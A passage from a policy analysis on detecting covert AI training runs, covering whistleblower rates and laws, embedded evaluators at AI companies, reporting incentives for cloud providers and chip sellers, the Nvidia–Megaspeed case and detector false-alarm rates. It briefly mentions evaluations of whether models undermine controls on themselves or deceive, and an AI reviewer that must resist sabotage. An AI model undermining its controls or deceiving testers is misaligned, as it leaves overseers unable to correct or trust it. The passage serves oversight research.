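Nobody has measured *p* for covert training runs. The nearest data for companies come from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light, so employees may expose about 6% of all frauds.

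To turn that into a value of *p*, we have to guess how many people know about a typical fraud. If 50 people know for two years, 6% implies a *p* of about 0.06% a year. If ten know, *p* is about 0.3%. At those rates, a covert run known to 200 people would have an 11% or 45% chance of being reported within a year. Both figures are probably a little low, because an employee might have reported some of the frauds that somebody else exposed first.

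State secrets can last much longer. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme, soon after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked for it, but no senior scientist revealed it to the West until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. If 10,000 of them understood its purpose for 15 years, that is one such report in 150,000 person-years, or a *p* of about 0.0007%. At that rate, a project with 200 people who understood its purpose would have roughly a one in 750 chance of exposure in a year.

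Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986, about two decades after the country probably built its first bomb. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. By contrast, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, while it was still under construction. This evidence omits programmes that nobody has exposed, so the true rates of exposure are presumably lower than the known cases suggest.

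AI researchers may be more willing to speak out than weapons scientists. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about AI risks. But those employees worked for famous companies in democracies, and most of the concerns were about publicly known work. A planner should probably treat 1% as optimistic for a company and assume far less for a state. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as strong against private groups and weak against states, which is consistent with assuming less for a state.

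### What the law protects

An employee in the United States who asked a lawyer before reporting an undeclared run would often get a discouraging answer.

California's SB 53 protects some staff who report dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. According to the text on FindLaw, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon. An engineer could seldom have reasonable cause to believe that a half-trained model poses such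 a danger if nobody had tested it.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents may report dangers under this rule, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors have no protection. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, though the employee can also sue.

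Any employee in California who reports a violation of the law is protected from retaliation, but failing to declare a training run isn't a violation there.

The law is stronger once a case reaches court. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The law also bans contracts that prevent protected reports, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. An internal channel may correct an honest oversight, but it does little if the company's leaders ordered the secrecy.

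The EU has a more suitable channel for undeclared runs. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider report violations anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. They could use it to report a provider that failed to give the Commission the required notice of a large training run. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three months is about as long as the 96-day run, so investigators would have to act well before that deadline to stop it. Confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who reported until 2 August 2026, when the EU's general whistleblower directive began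 to cover breaches of the AI Act.

The main federal proposal in the United States is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which has not become law. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager with the authority to act. The protection would cover reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI, or of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Federal law has used the danger standard for decades, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and courts have not required people to wait for a catastrophe. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress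 treats as must-pass.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the phrase about responding appropriately would require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer could then cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. They recommend deleting the phrase and also covering violations of state AI laws.

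| Law or bill | Who could report | Would a missing declaration be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and Labor Code | Employees; only some for dangers that break no law | No, because California requires no declaration |
| EU AI Act | People with a professional connection to the provider | Yes, if the provider had a duty to notify |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Only if another federal law required the declaration |

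A duty to declare training runs would therefore achieve much of what a whistleblower law does. An employee would only have to show reasonable grounds to think the company had trained a model without declaring it, and would no longer have to predict what the model might do.

Whether protection works can also depend on how the law defines an employee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at listed companies, but Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor's narrow reading of it led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary. A covert training run could easily belong to a subsidiary too. The Senate bill largely avoids this problem because its definition of an employer includes contractors, subcontractors and agents.

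### Rewards, contracts and safety

Legal protection at best returns people who report to roughly where they started, but a reward can make up for some of the risk. The SEC's whistleblower programme, which Scher proposes as a model, pays 10–30% of the sanctions that the government collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. There is some evidence that rewards lead more employees to report. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

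A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is large only if the penalty is large. The maximum penalty for most violations of SB 53 is $1 million, so a reward on the SEC's scale would be $100,000 to $300,000, although the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. A fine of $138 million, the rental cost of the example run, would support a reward of $14 million to $41 million.

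If rewards for witnesses are paid out of fines, the treaty body would need its own fund to pay them, because a government that breaks a treaty may never pay its fine. A witness might also delay reporting until the offence, and therefore the fine, has grown. Paying more for reports that arrive before training is finished would discourage that.

OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's equity after press coverage, but other employees can't count on the same outcome. Under the Senate bill, no contract can waive its protections. Gitau and colleagues want it to also forbid companies from discouraging reports at all, as an SEC rule does, because an employee who has signed a frightening agreement may not know that part of it is unenforceable. The bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but it doesn't mention equity, which can be worth more to a senior researcher than salary. It also doesn't stop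 an employer from retaliating through a worker's visa.

Anonymity is hard to maintain when few people know about a training run. If only 20 people know, a detailed unsigned report may still identify its author, while a vague one gives investigators little to check. Investigators could protect the source by finding the same facts elsewhere before confronting the company. For staff on a state project, the danger may extend to their families. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to the staff and their families, although this helps only those who can leave the country.

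### Mistaken and malicious reports

Existing programmes receive many reports that lead nowhere. In its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and made awards to 47 whistleblowers. Awards come years after tips and only in large cases, so the lack of an award does not mean a tip was false. Company hotlines have a better record. NAVEX, which runs such hotlines, has found in recent years that a typical organisation substantiates 40% to 45% of its reports. These include complaints about bullying and expenses, which are easier to check than a secret training run. Neither source gives the number of reports that were deliberate lies.

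False reports about AI might still be manageable, because few people have the relevant expertise. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI development. If there are 20,000, and 0.5% of them (my guess) send in a mistaken or malicious report each year, investigators will receive 100 false reports. If they also received one true report, the positive predictive value would be only about 1%, but they would have just two reports a week to check. The Chinese system for unexplained pneumonia would have had to handle hundreds of thousands of reports.

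A good form would filter out some unfounded reports by asking for details that investigators can check, such as the site, the dates and the number of chips. A disgruntled employee or a competitor could invent those details, but would run some risk if the law punishes deliberate lies. The Senate bill protects people who reasonably believe what they report, so it would cover honest mistakes but not known falsehoods. Someone trying to protect a real covert run could also flood the central body with false reports, much as two people accounted for over half of the SEC's tips. An anonymous channel makes this easier, so the body would need a way to group reports that probably come from one source.

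### Fewer witnesses as AI does more of the research

Companies are automating AI research, which reduces the number of people who need to know about a project. Scher notes that most AI research currently requires human experts and compute, but will require only compute once AI systems are good enough at it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a project within a year, cutting the number who know from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a report in that year from 87% to 18%. It might fall further, because the people who remain are likely to be the most senior and trusted, with the most to lose.

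Even with automation, people will still have to install the chips, repair the cooling and pay the electricity bill. They can report an unexplained building full of computers, but most won't know what it is for, so their reports will resemble the weaker signals from utilities and suppliers.

An AI system could partly replace human witnesses by reviewing a company's code and experiment logs and flagging anything prohibited. Scher considers such automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations, and thinks that monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people closely. But the reviewing system must resist tricks and sabotage, and inspectors need to be sure that it has access to all the code. This method also cannot detect violations at organisations that have not agreed to the review.

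### Evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, some AI companies have let in outsiders whose careers don't depend on them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace.

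*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report from inside the company, shows both the value and the limits of a right to publish. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

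OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors.

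| Arrangement | What the outsiders may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Its own assessments, with redactions that it can disclose |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models during training, testing and internal use, for four months | Public reports, including the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal tests of model behaviour, for six weeks | Its findings and the conditions of its work |
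| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Their findings, subject to redactions and delays |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's six-person team, whose task is to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Neither job involves searching for undeclared compute, so an assessor could complete either one perfectly without learning that the company was training another model elsewhere.

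Embedded evaluators have an advantage in timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier in development. Someone present during a covert run could likewise raise an alarm before the run finishes. An evaluator with broad access might notice chips missing from the accounts, or hear colleagues mention a project that isn't in the files.

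It is less clear whom the evaluator could then tell. As Gitau and colleagues read the Senate bill, it doesn't protect researchers at outside evaluation organisations when they report on the AI company, because they don't work for the company. Anthropic also says it may need to keep compute and training information confidential. To use evaluators as sentinels, a network would need legal protection for them and a clause in every access agreement that lets them report a suspected undeclared run to the regulator without the company's consent.

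Six companies that signed a White House accord in September (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines also don't specify what the auditors may see or publish. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest clouds, are not among the six.

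The SAFE AI Act, which provides for government evaluators, would give such access a legal basis. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where, as Scher points out, the US regulator has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American plant since 1978. But those inspectors work at licensed plants, and AI evaluators likewise work only at companies that have admitted them or that the government knows to regulate, so a secret project would have no evaluators. Evaluators elsewhere could at most provide a lead, such as news that several of a company's best engineers have moved to an affiliate that nobody will discuss.

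## Giving companies and governments reasons to report

The best evidence of a covert run may be in the records of a company that is profiting from it, such as the cloud provider that rents out the chips. A government has a similar conflict of interest when the developer is a national champion. Either may lose more by reporting than by staying silent. Public health officials, veterinarians and bank regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, with mixed results.

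### What a country can lose by reporting an outbreak

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the coronavirus, soon named Omicron. A day later, Britain announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the European Union and the United States quickly imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing. WHO advised against blanket travel bans but had no power to stop them. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples from 19 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

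When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, put the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the disease cost Peru in health care and lost work. In November 2002, officials in Guangdong alerted Beijing to a cluster of unusual pneumonia, but China did not tell WHO about SARS until February 2003.

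Malani and Laxminarayan treat reporting as a calculation. A government that reports an outbreak gets medical help but suffers sanctions, so it reports only if

cost of sanctions ≤ (chance of an epidemic without help − chance with help) × cost of an epidemic to that country.

Suppose help would cut the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, and an epidemic would cost the country $2 billion. Reporting is then worth at most $400 million to a government that doesn't count harm to other countries, and a loss like Peru's would be enough to deter it from reporting.

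*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) uses a fuller model to show that sanctions don't always discourage reporting. If trading partners also restrict trade with countries that have reported nothing but might be hiding an outbreak, a country loses trade even if it stays silent, so an honest report adds less to its losses. Better tests may not lead to more reports. An accurate test makes a report more convincing, so partners react to it more strongly, but it also makes the absence of a report more reassuring. A cloud provider that bought a better classifier for detecting training could likewise be no more likely to report what it finds.

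Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Fewer countries reported cases after vaccination rules for pilgrims to Mecca became stricter, and reporting rose once countries that declared an outbreak could get vaccine. With only two such events, it's hard to rule out other causes, but both changes are in the direction the model predicts.

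### Paying farmers for sick animals

Farmers who report an infected herd usually lose it, because the government kills the animals to stop the disease. Many governments therefore pay compensation. If they pay too little, farmers may hide the disease, which *Qingdao Cull Indemnity* describes with the old phrase "shoot, shovel and shut up".

Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, model the farmer's choice. A farmer who hides the disease can sell the animals for what they will fetch, but may get caught, in which case the government kills them anyway and subtracts a fine from the compensation. In a simplified version with a farmer who cares only about average income, reporting pays if

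fine > (1 − *q*)/*q* × (secret sale value − compensation),

where *q* is the chance of getting caught. If a herd would fetch $100,000, compensation is $60,000 and *q* is 10%, the fine has to exceed $360,000. Raising compensation to $90,000 cuts the necessary fine to $90,000.

Very generous compensation creates a different problem by discouraging prevention. If a scheme covers the animals and all the lost business, a farmer with an infected herd ends up better off than a neighbour who spent money on keeping the disease out, so few people would bother with fences, disinfectant or quarantine for new animals. Gramig and colleagues conclude that a government needs two separate tools, a fine to secure reporting and only partial compensation to keep prevention worthwhile.

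They also suggest paying less compensation when a large share of the herd is infected, since that may be a sign of neglect. This would be unfair for diseases so contagious that careful farmers' herds catch them too. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture took a more direct approach and made compensation for bird flu conditional on the precautions a farmer had taken beforehand, according to Tonsor and Schulz (2018).

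A cloud provider's checks on its customers are the closest equivalent to a farmer's precautions. If a government paid providers in full for every contract they lost by reporting, providers would have little reason to turn away a suspicious customer. They could sign the contract, report the customer and be paid whether or not they lost the contract. Compensation should therefore cover only part of the loss and go only to providers that can show they checked the customer before signing.

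### When a company would report its customer

A company that only cares about money will report if

*d* × *F* > *C*,

where *d* is the chance that someone discovers its silence, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of reporting. Suppose a provider is certain that a customer is carrying out a covert run, and reporting would end a contract worth $50 million in profit. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. (If discovery would end the contract anyway, $450 million is enough, by the same reasoning as for the farmer.)

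Penalties in existing law are far below this level. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for most violations at $1 million, which would not outweigh the contract even if discovery were certain. A fine equal to the example run's $138 million rental bill would outweigh it only if the chance of discovery were above 36%.

Providers will seldom be certain, which makes matters worse. If the provider thinks there is a chance *s* that the customer is hiding a run, and it pays a penalty only if that turns out to be true, the condition becomes

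*s* × *d* × *F* > *C*.

At a suspicion of 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. Most cloud companies could not pay that, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, raising it further adds no deterrence. The government could threaten executives with prison instead, but juries may be reluctant to convict someone for ignoring a one-in-twenty suspicion.

Some companies will report because they think it's right or because they fear for their reputation. But a network that depends on these motives will get the fewest reports from the companies an evader would choose.

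### How banks came to report too much

Since 1996, US banks have had to report transactions they find suspicious. They seldom lose much by filing a report, but can lose tens of millions of dollars by failing to file one. AmSouth Bank, for example, paid $50 million in 2004.

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this can backfire. In its model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes a transaction the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

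If fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor. With moderate fines, it reports only the transactions that look suspicious. With high fines, it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts ranks this worst of the three, because the bank also pays for monitoring and paperwork.

Suppose 1% of transactions are criminal and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only what looks suspicious, about 8% of its reports will involve real crimes. If it reports everything, the figure falls to 1%, the same as the rate among all transactions, so the reports don't help investigators tell which transactions are criminal.

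The same thing could happen with cloud providers. Rearranging the earlier condition, a provider reports any customer for whom its suspicion exceeds *C* ÷ (*d* × *F*). With the $500 million penalty and a 10% chance of discovery, this gives:

| Cost of making a report | Suspicion at which the provider reports |
|---|---|
| $50 million (the customer leaves) | 100% |
| $5 million | 10% |
| $500,000 | 1% |
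| $5,000 (staff time only) | 0.01% |

So if a penalty is barely enough to make the provider report when a report costs it the whole contract, the same penalty would be far too high if a report cost only $5,000. The provider would then report any customer with more than a one in 10,000 chance of hiding a run, which probably means every large customer.

American data from the period fit Takáts's account. Fines by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual suspicious activity reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, and FinCEN complained of "defensive filing". But the data are national totals for only a few years, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in priorities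 after the attacks of September 2001.

Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, up from fewer than 700,000 in 2004. It's less clear how useful the reports are. When the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks about their 2017 reports, the median bank said law enforcement had followed up on about 4% of them. Banks have an interest in a low figure, and they don't always hear when an investigator uses a report. But in a 2020 survey of six federal law-enforcement agencies by the US Government Accountability Office, about 72% of staff said they had used banks' reports, including routine reports of large cash transactions, in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

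Both findings could be right. A report that prompts no inquiry when it arrives may still help an investigator who searches the database for a suspect's name two years later. That is valuable for solving fraud cases, but it would come too late to stop a 96-day training run.

Stricter enforcement doesn't always lower the average quality of reports, either. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Perhaps those banks had been reporting too little before.

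### What Nvidia checked at Megaspeed

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the December 2026 congressional hearings, are the best-documented case of an AI chip seller trying to police its own customer. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs records cited in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. If those chips were as fast as H100s on average, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

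*Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a *New York Times* investigation reposted by World Trade Scanner, reports that Nvidia's compliance team looked into who owned Megaspeed and that Nvidia staff visited the company's sites several times. In October 2025, Nvidia said that Megaspeed's parent company was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, and that a visit that week had turned up no evidence of diversion. Reporters followed Megaspeed's business listings to a Malaysian data centre, a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur.

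More than half of the imported chips were from Nvidia's recent Blackwell line, which implies at least 68,000 of them, but Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand during their visits. The rest may have been in storage or at sites the teams didn't visit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that US officials noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres. A visitor can confirm that the chips on display are real, but needs a list of everything the customer received to find missing ones. Even then, the count may soon be out of date, as Tom's Hardware describes other smuggling schemes in which people removed chips from servers after an inspection.

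Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed before the October visit, having put the company on its block list in June 2025. It describes this step as voluntary because the government had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor formally told Nvidia that it needed a licence to supply it. Gioino (2026) notes in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month before the block. The timing suggests that the request may have prompted the block, but the reason remains unclear. According to the committee's Republican majority, when House committees interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December 2026, he could not recall or did not know why the sales had stopped or what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

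The customs records show another batch of Blackwell chips reaching Megaspeed in autumn 2025, months after the block. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build them into servers, so a customer that Nvidia has cut off may still be able to buy from those companies or receive earlier orders.

Huang has changed his position on smuggling in general. He had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion to China (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). In the December interview he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had gone there, and two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said that the diversion happened further down the supply chain and that the end users were "not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia was still investigating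 companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

Much remains unproven. Jensen Huang testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, and his admission about smuggling didn't name any company. A server with 72 restricted Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). One server is a very small part of the gap, and a link to a former executive doesn't establish that Megaspeed sent it. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. Nobody has publicly shown that the chips trained a particular model.

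The affair is still a warning about relying on sellers. Suppose a seller expects another $4.6 billion in sales to a customer like Megaspeed, half of it profit. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $23 billion to outweigh that profit. A seller may also prefer not to look too closely, because it can't be guilty of hiding what it never found out. Members of Congress accused Huang of "willful blindness", which he could deny, and Nvidia's own checks couldn't settle the matter. Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) describes his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative, as undisclosed.

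### Making reports cheap but still worth reading

One way to avoid getting too few reports or too many is to separate reports of facts from reports of suspicions. US banks already do this. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and auditors can check afterwards whether they did. Banks also file suspicious activity reports, partly to catch people who split their deposits to stay below that limit.

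The government could require cloud providers to report every customer that rents more than a set number of chips, and chip sellers to report every shipment and resale they know of. It could then punish an omission without proving that the customer was hiding anything, so a company couldn't excuse itself by saying that its suspicion was weak. Companies would also have less reason to avoid reporting, because being on a list of all large customers isn't an accusation. But the government would collect a lot of routine data about innocent businesses, and evaders will try to stay below the threshold.

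The law should also require the company to carry out specific checks, such as identifying the customer's owners and comparing its chips with a shipping list. Otherwise, a penalty for failing to report known facts gives the company a reason to know as little as possible.

**Independent checks.** Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% would cut the penalty needed to offset the $50 million contract from $500 million to $100 million. Inspectors could raise that chance by making surprise visits and comparing a provider's reports with records from chip makers and utilities, but they would need money, staff and access to commercial secrets. The penalty should fall as the checks improve, because a higher chance of discovery encourages defensive reports just as a higher fine does. Takáts draws the same conclusion about banks. Nvidia has developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the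 location of its chips. It might make checks cheaper, but Huang told the Senate that not every customer or country would accept it.

Keeping reports confidential when the customer is cleared would reduce the penalty needed to make providers report. If customers hear about every report, an honest one may leave in anger. If investigators work quietly, the provider loses the contract only if the customer really is hiding a run. The expected cost of reporting is then *s* × $50 million, plus a little paperwork. The expected penalty for silence is also proportional to *s*, so *s* cancels out and the necessary penalty is about $500 million at any level of suspicion. Without confidentiality, it was $10 billion at a suspicion of 5%.

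Investigators need secrecy because a guilty customer who hears of a report can wipe the evidence. For much the same reason, US law forbids banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the central body is ignoring good reports or harassing innocent companies. A court or an independent auditor would have to review a sample of closed cases.

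**Protection for honest mistakes.** The risk of being sued by an innocent customer discourages providers from reporting. US banks have legal immunity for their reports, but courts have disagreed over whether it covers reports made in bad faith. A law on AI should therefore state that it protects only reports made honestly and on reasonable grounds. Immunity would still leave the innocent customer with the losses from a mistaken inspection. A public fund could cover at least the direct losses, such as downtime.

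Takáts proposes another kind of safe harbour, in which banks with a good reporting record are exempt from fines for a period, which would reduce the pressure to report everything. This would be riskier for AI, because a provider could build a good record by reporting small customers and then fail to report one that mattered.

**Fees for reports based on suspicion.** Takáts also suggests charging for reports, because each unnecessary one makes the rest less useful. In the table above, a fee of $500,000 would raise the threshold for cheap reports from 0.01% to about 1%. Cutting the penalty from $500 million to $5 million would have the same effect, but the provider might then have too little reason to monitor its customers at all. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee changed behaviour without acting as a tax.

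A fee would be a mistake where reporting already costs too much, and it would fall hardest on small providers. Staff should never have to pay one, given the risks they already take. A sensible compromise might be to start without fees, ask each provider to rank its suspicions and give reasons, and charge only if low-quality reports become a problem. Takáts's results depend on the assumption that a short report can't convey how suspicious the bank is, but a ranked list with reasons would convey at least some of that.

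Governments can't fine each other in the same way, so a treaty would have to rely on how its members react. Partners could agree in advance to respond mildly when a state finds a covert run by one of its own companies, reports it promptly and lets inspectors in. They could also restrict chip sales to states that report nothing and refuse inspections, the sort of sanction that encourages disclosure in Malani and Laxminarayan's model. But a state could let a run finish, keep the model and then report the run to claim the milder treatment. The agreement should therefore offer leniency only if the run stops and the state gives up the resulting model, though inspectors may be unable to confirm that it kept no copy.

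## Setting the alarm level and counting the cost of false alarms

Even if every sentinel reports honestly, most alarms that reach the central body will probably be false, because covert runs are rare. The body therefore has to decide how much evidence justifies asking for a company's records, and how much more justifies sending inspectors.

### One covert run in 10,000 workloads

Take 10,000 computing workloads, one of which is a covert training run. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 96.9%, will almost certainly flag the covert run. It will also flag 3.06% of the 9,999 innocent workloads, which is about 306. The positive predictive value is

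0.989 ÷ (0.989 + 306) ≈ 0.3%.

Nobody knows what fraction of workloads are covert. If it were one in 1,000, the share of alarms that are real would rise to about 3%, which still means more than 30 false alarms for each real one.

"False alarm rate" can mean different things, so officials who quote one need to say which they mean. The 3% above is the share of innocent workloads that trigger an alarm. *Definitions of system attributes*, a glossary based on CDC guidelines from 2001, uses the term for the share of alarms that are false, which here is 99.7%.

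Odds make it easier to add a second test. Before any test, the odds that a particular workload is covert are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate:

0.989 ÷ 0.0306 ≈ 32.

The second test could be the building-level power meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which detected 96% of undisguised runs in the hardest conditions, with 1% false alarms. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 96. If the two tests err independently, flags from both multiply the odds by 32 × 96 ≈ 3,100. The odds become 3,100 to 9,999, a probability of about 24%. Requiring both flags leaves about three of the 306 false alarms and slightly lowers the chance of catching the covert run, to 95%.

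This leaves an investigator much better off, though three in four alarms are still false. The calculation is only an illustration, because one set of figures comes from 30-second readings of real chips and the other from five-minute readings of simulated buildings.

### When two tests make the same mistake

The 24% figure assumes that the two tests are independent, which is doubtful because both rely heavily on power use. Some innocent work resembles training on both tests.

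One likely source of false alarms is prefill, the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill works the chip hard, as training does. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on recordings from another experiment. The version that had learned from examples of disguised training flagged all of the prefill as training. The version without those examples flagged only 2.4% of it, but completely missed a run in which training shared the chip with inference. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, servers devoted to prefill may also have the regular cycle that the building meter is used to detect.

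Suppose that one in 20 of the 306 false alarms comes from work of this kind, and that the meter always flags it. About 18 false alarms then remain after both tests instead of three, and the positive predictive value drops from 24% to 5%. If the share is one in five, the predictive value drops to 1.5%. A modest overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of the second test, so the central body should measure the overlap on known innocent workloads before it relies on the combined figure.

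### BioWatch

BioWatch, the US network of air sensors for biological attack, had a similar problem. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2003, and it grew to about 600 air collectors in more than 30 cities. Staff take the filters to laboratories, which test them for DNA from five dangerous agents. If the first test for an agent is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other parts of that agent's DNA, and declares an alarm only if those are positive too.

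The US Government Accountability Office's *Biosurveillance* (2015) reports that the system produced 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none of which was linked to an attack or a threat to public health.

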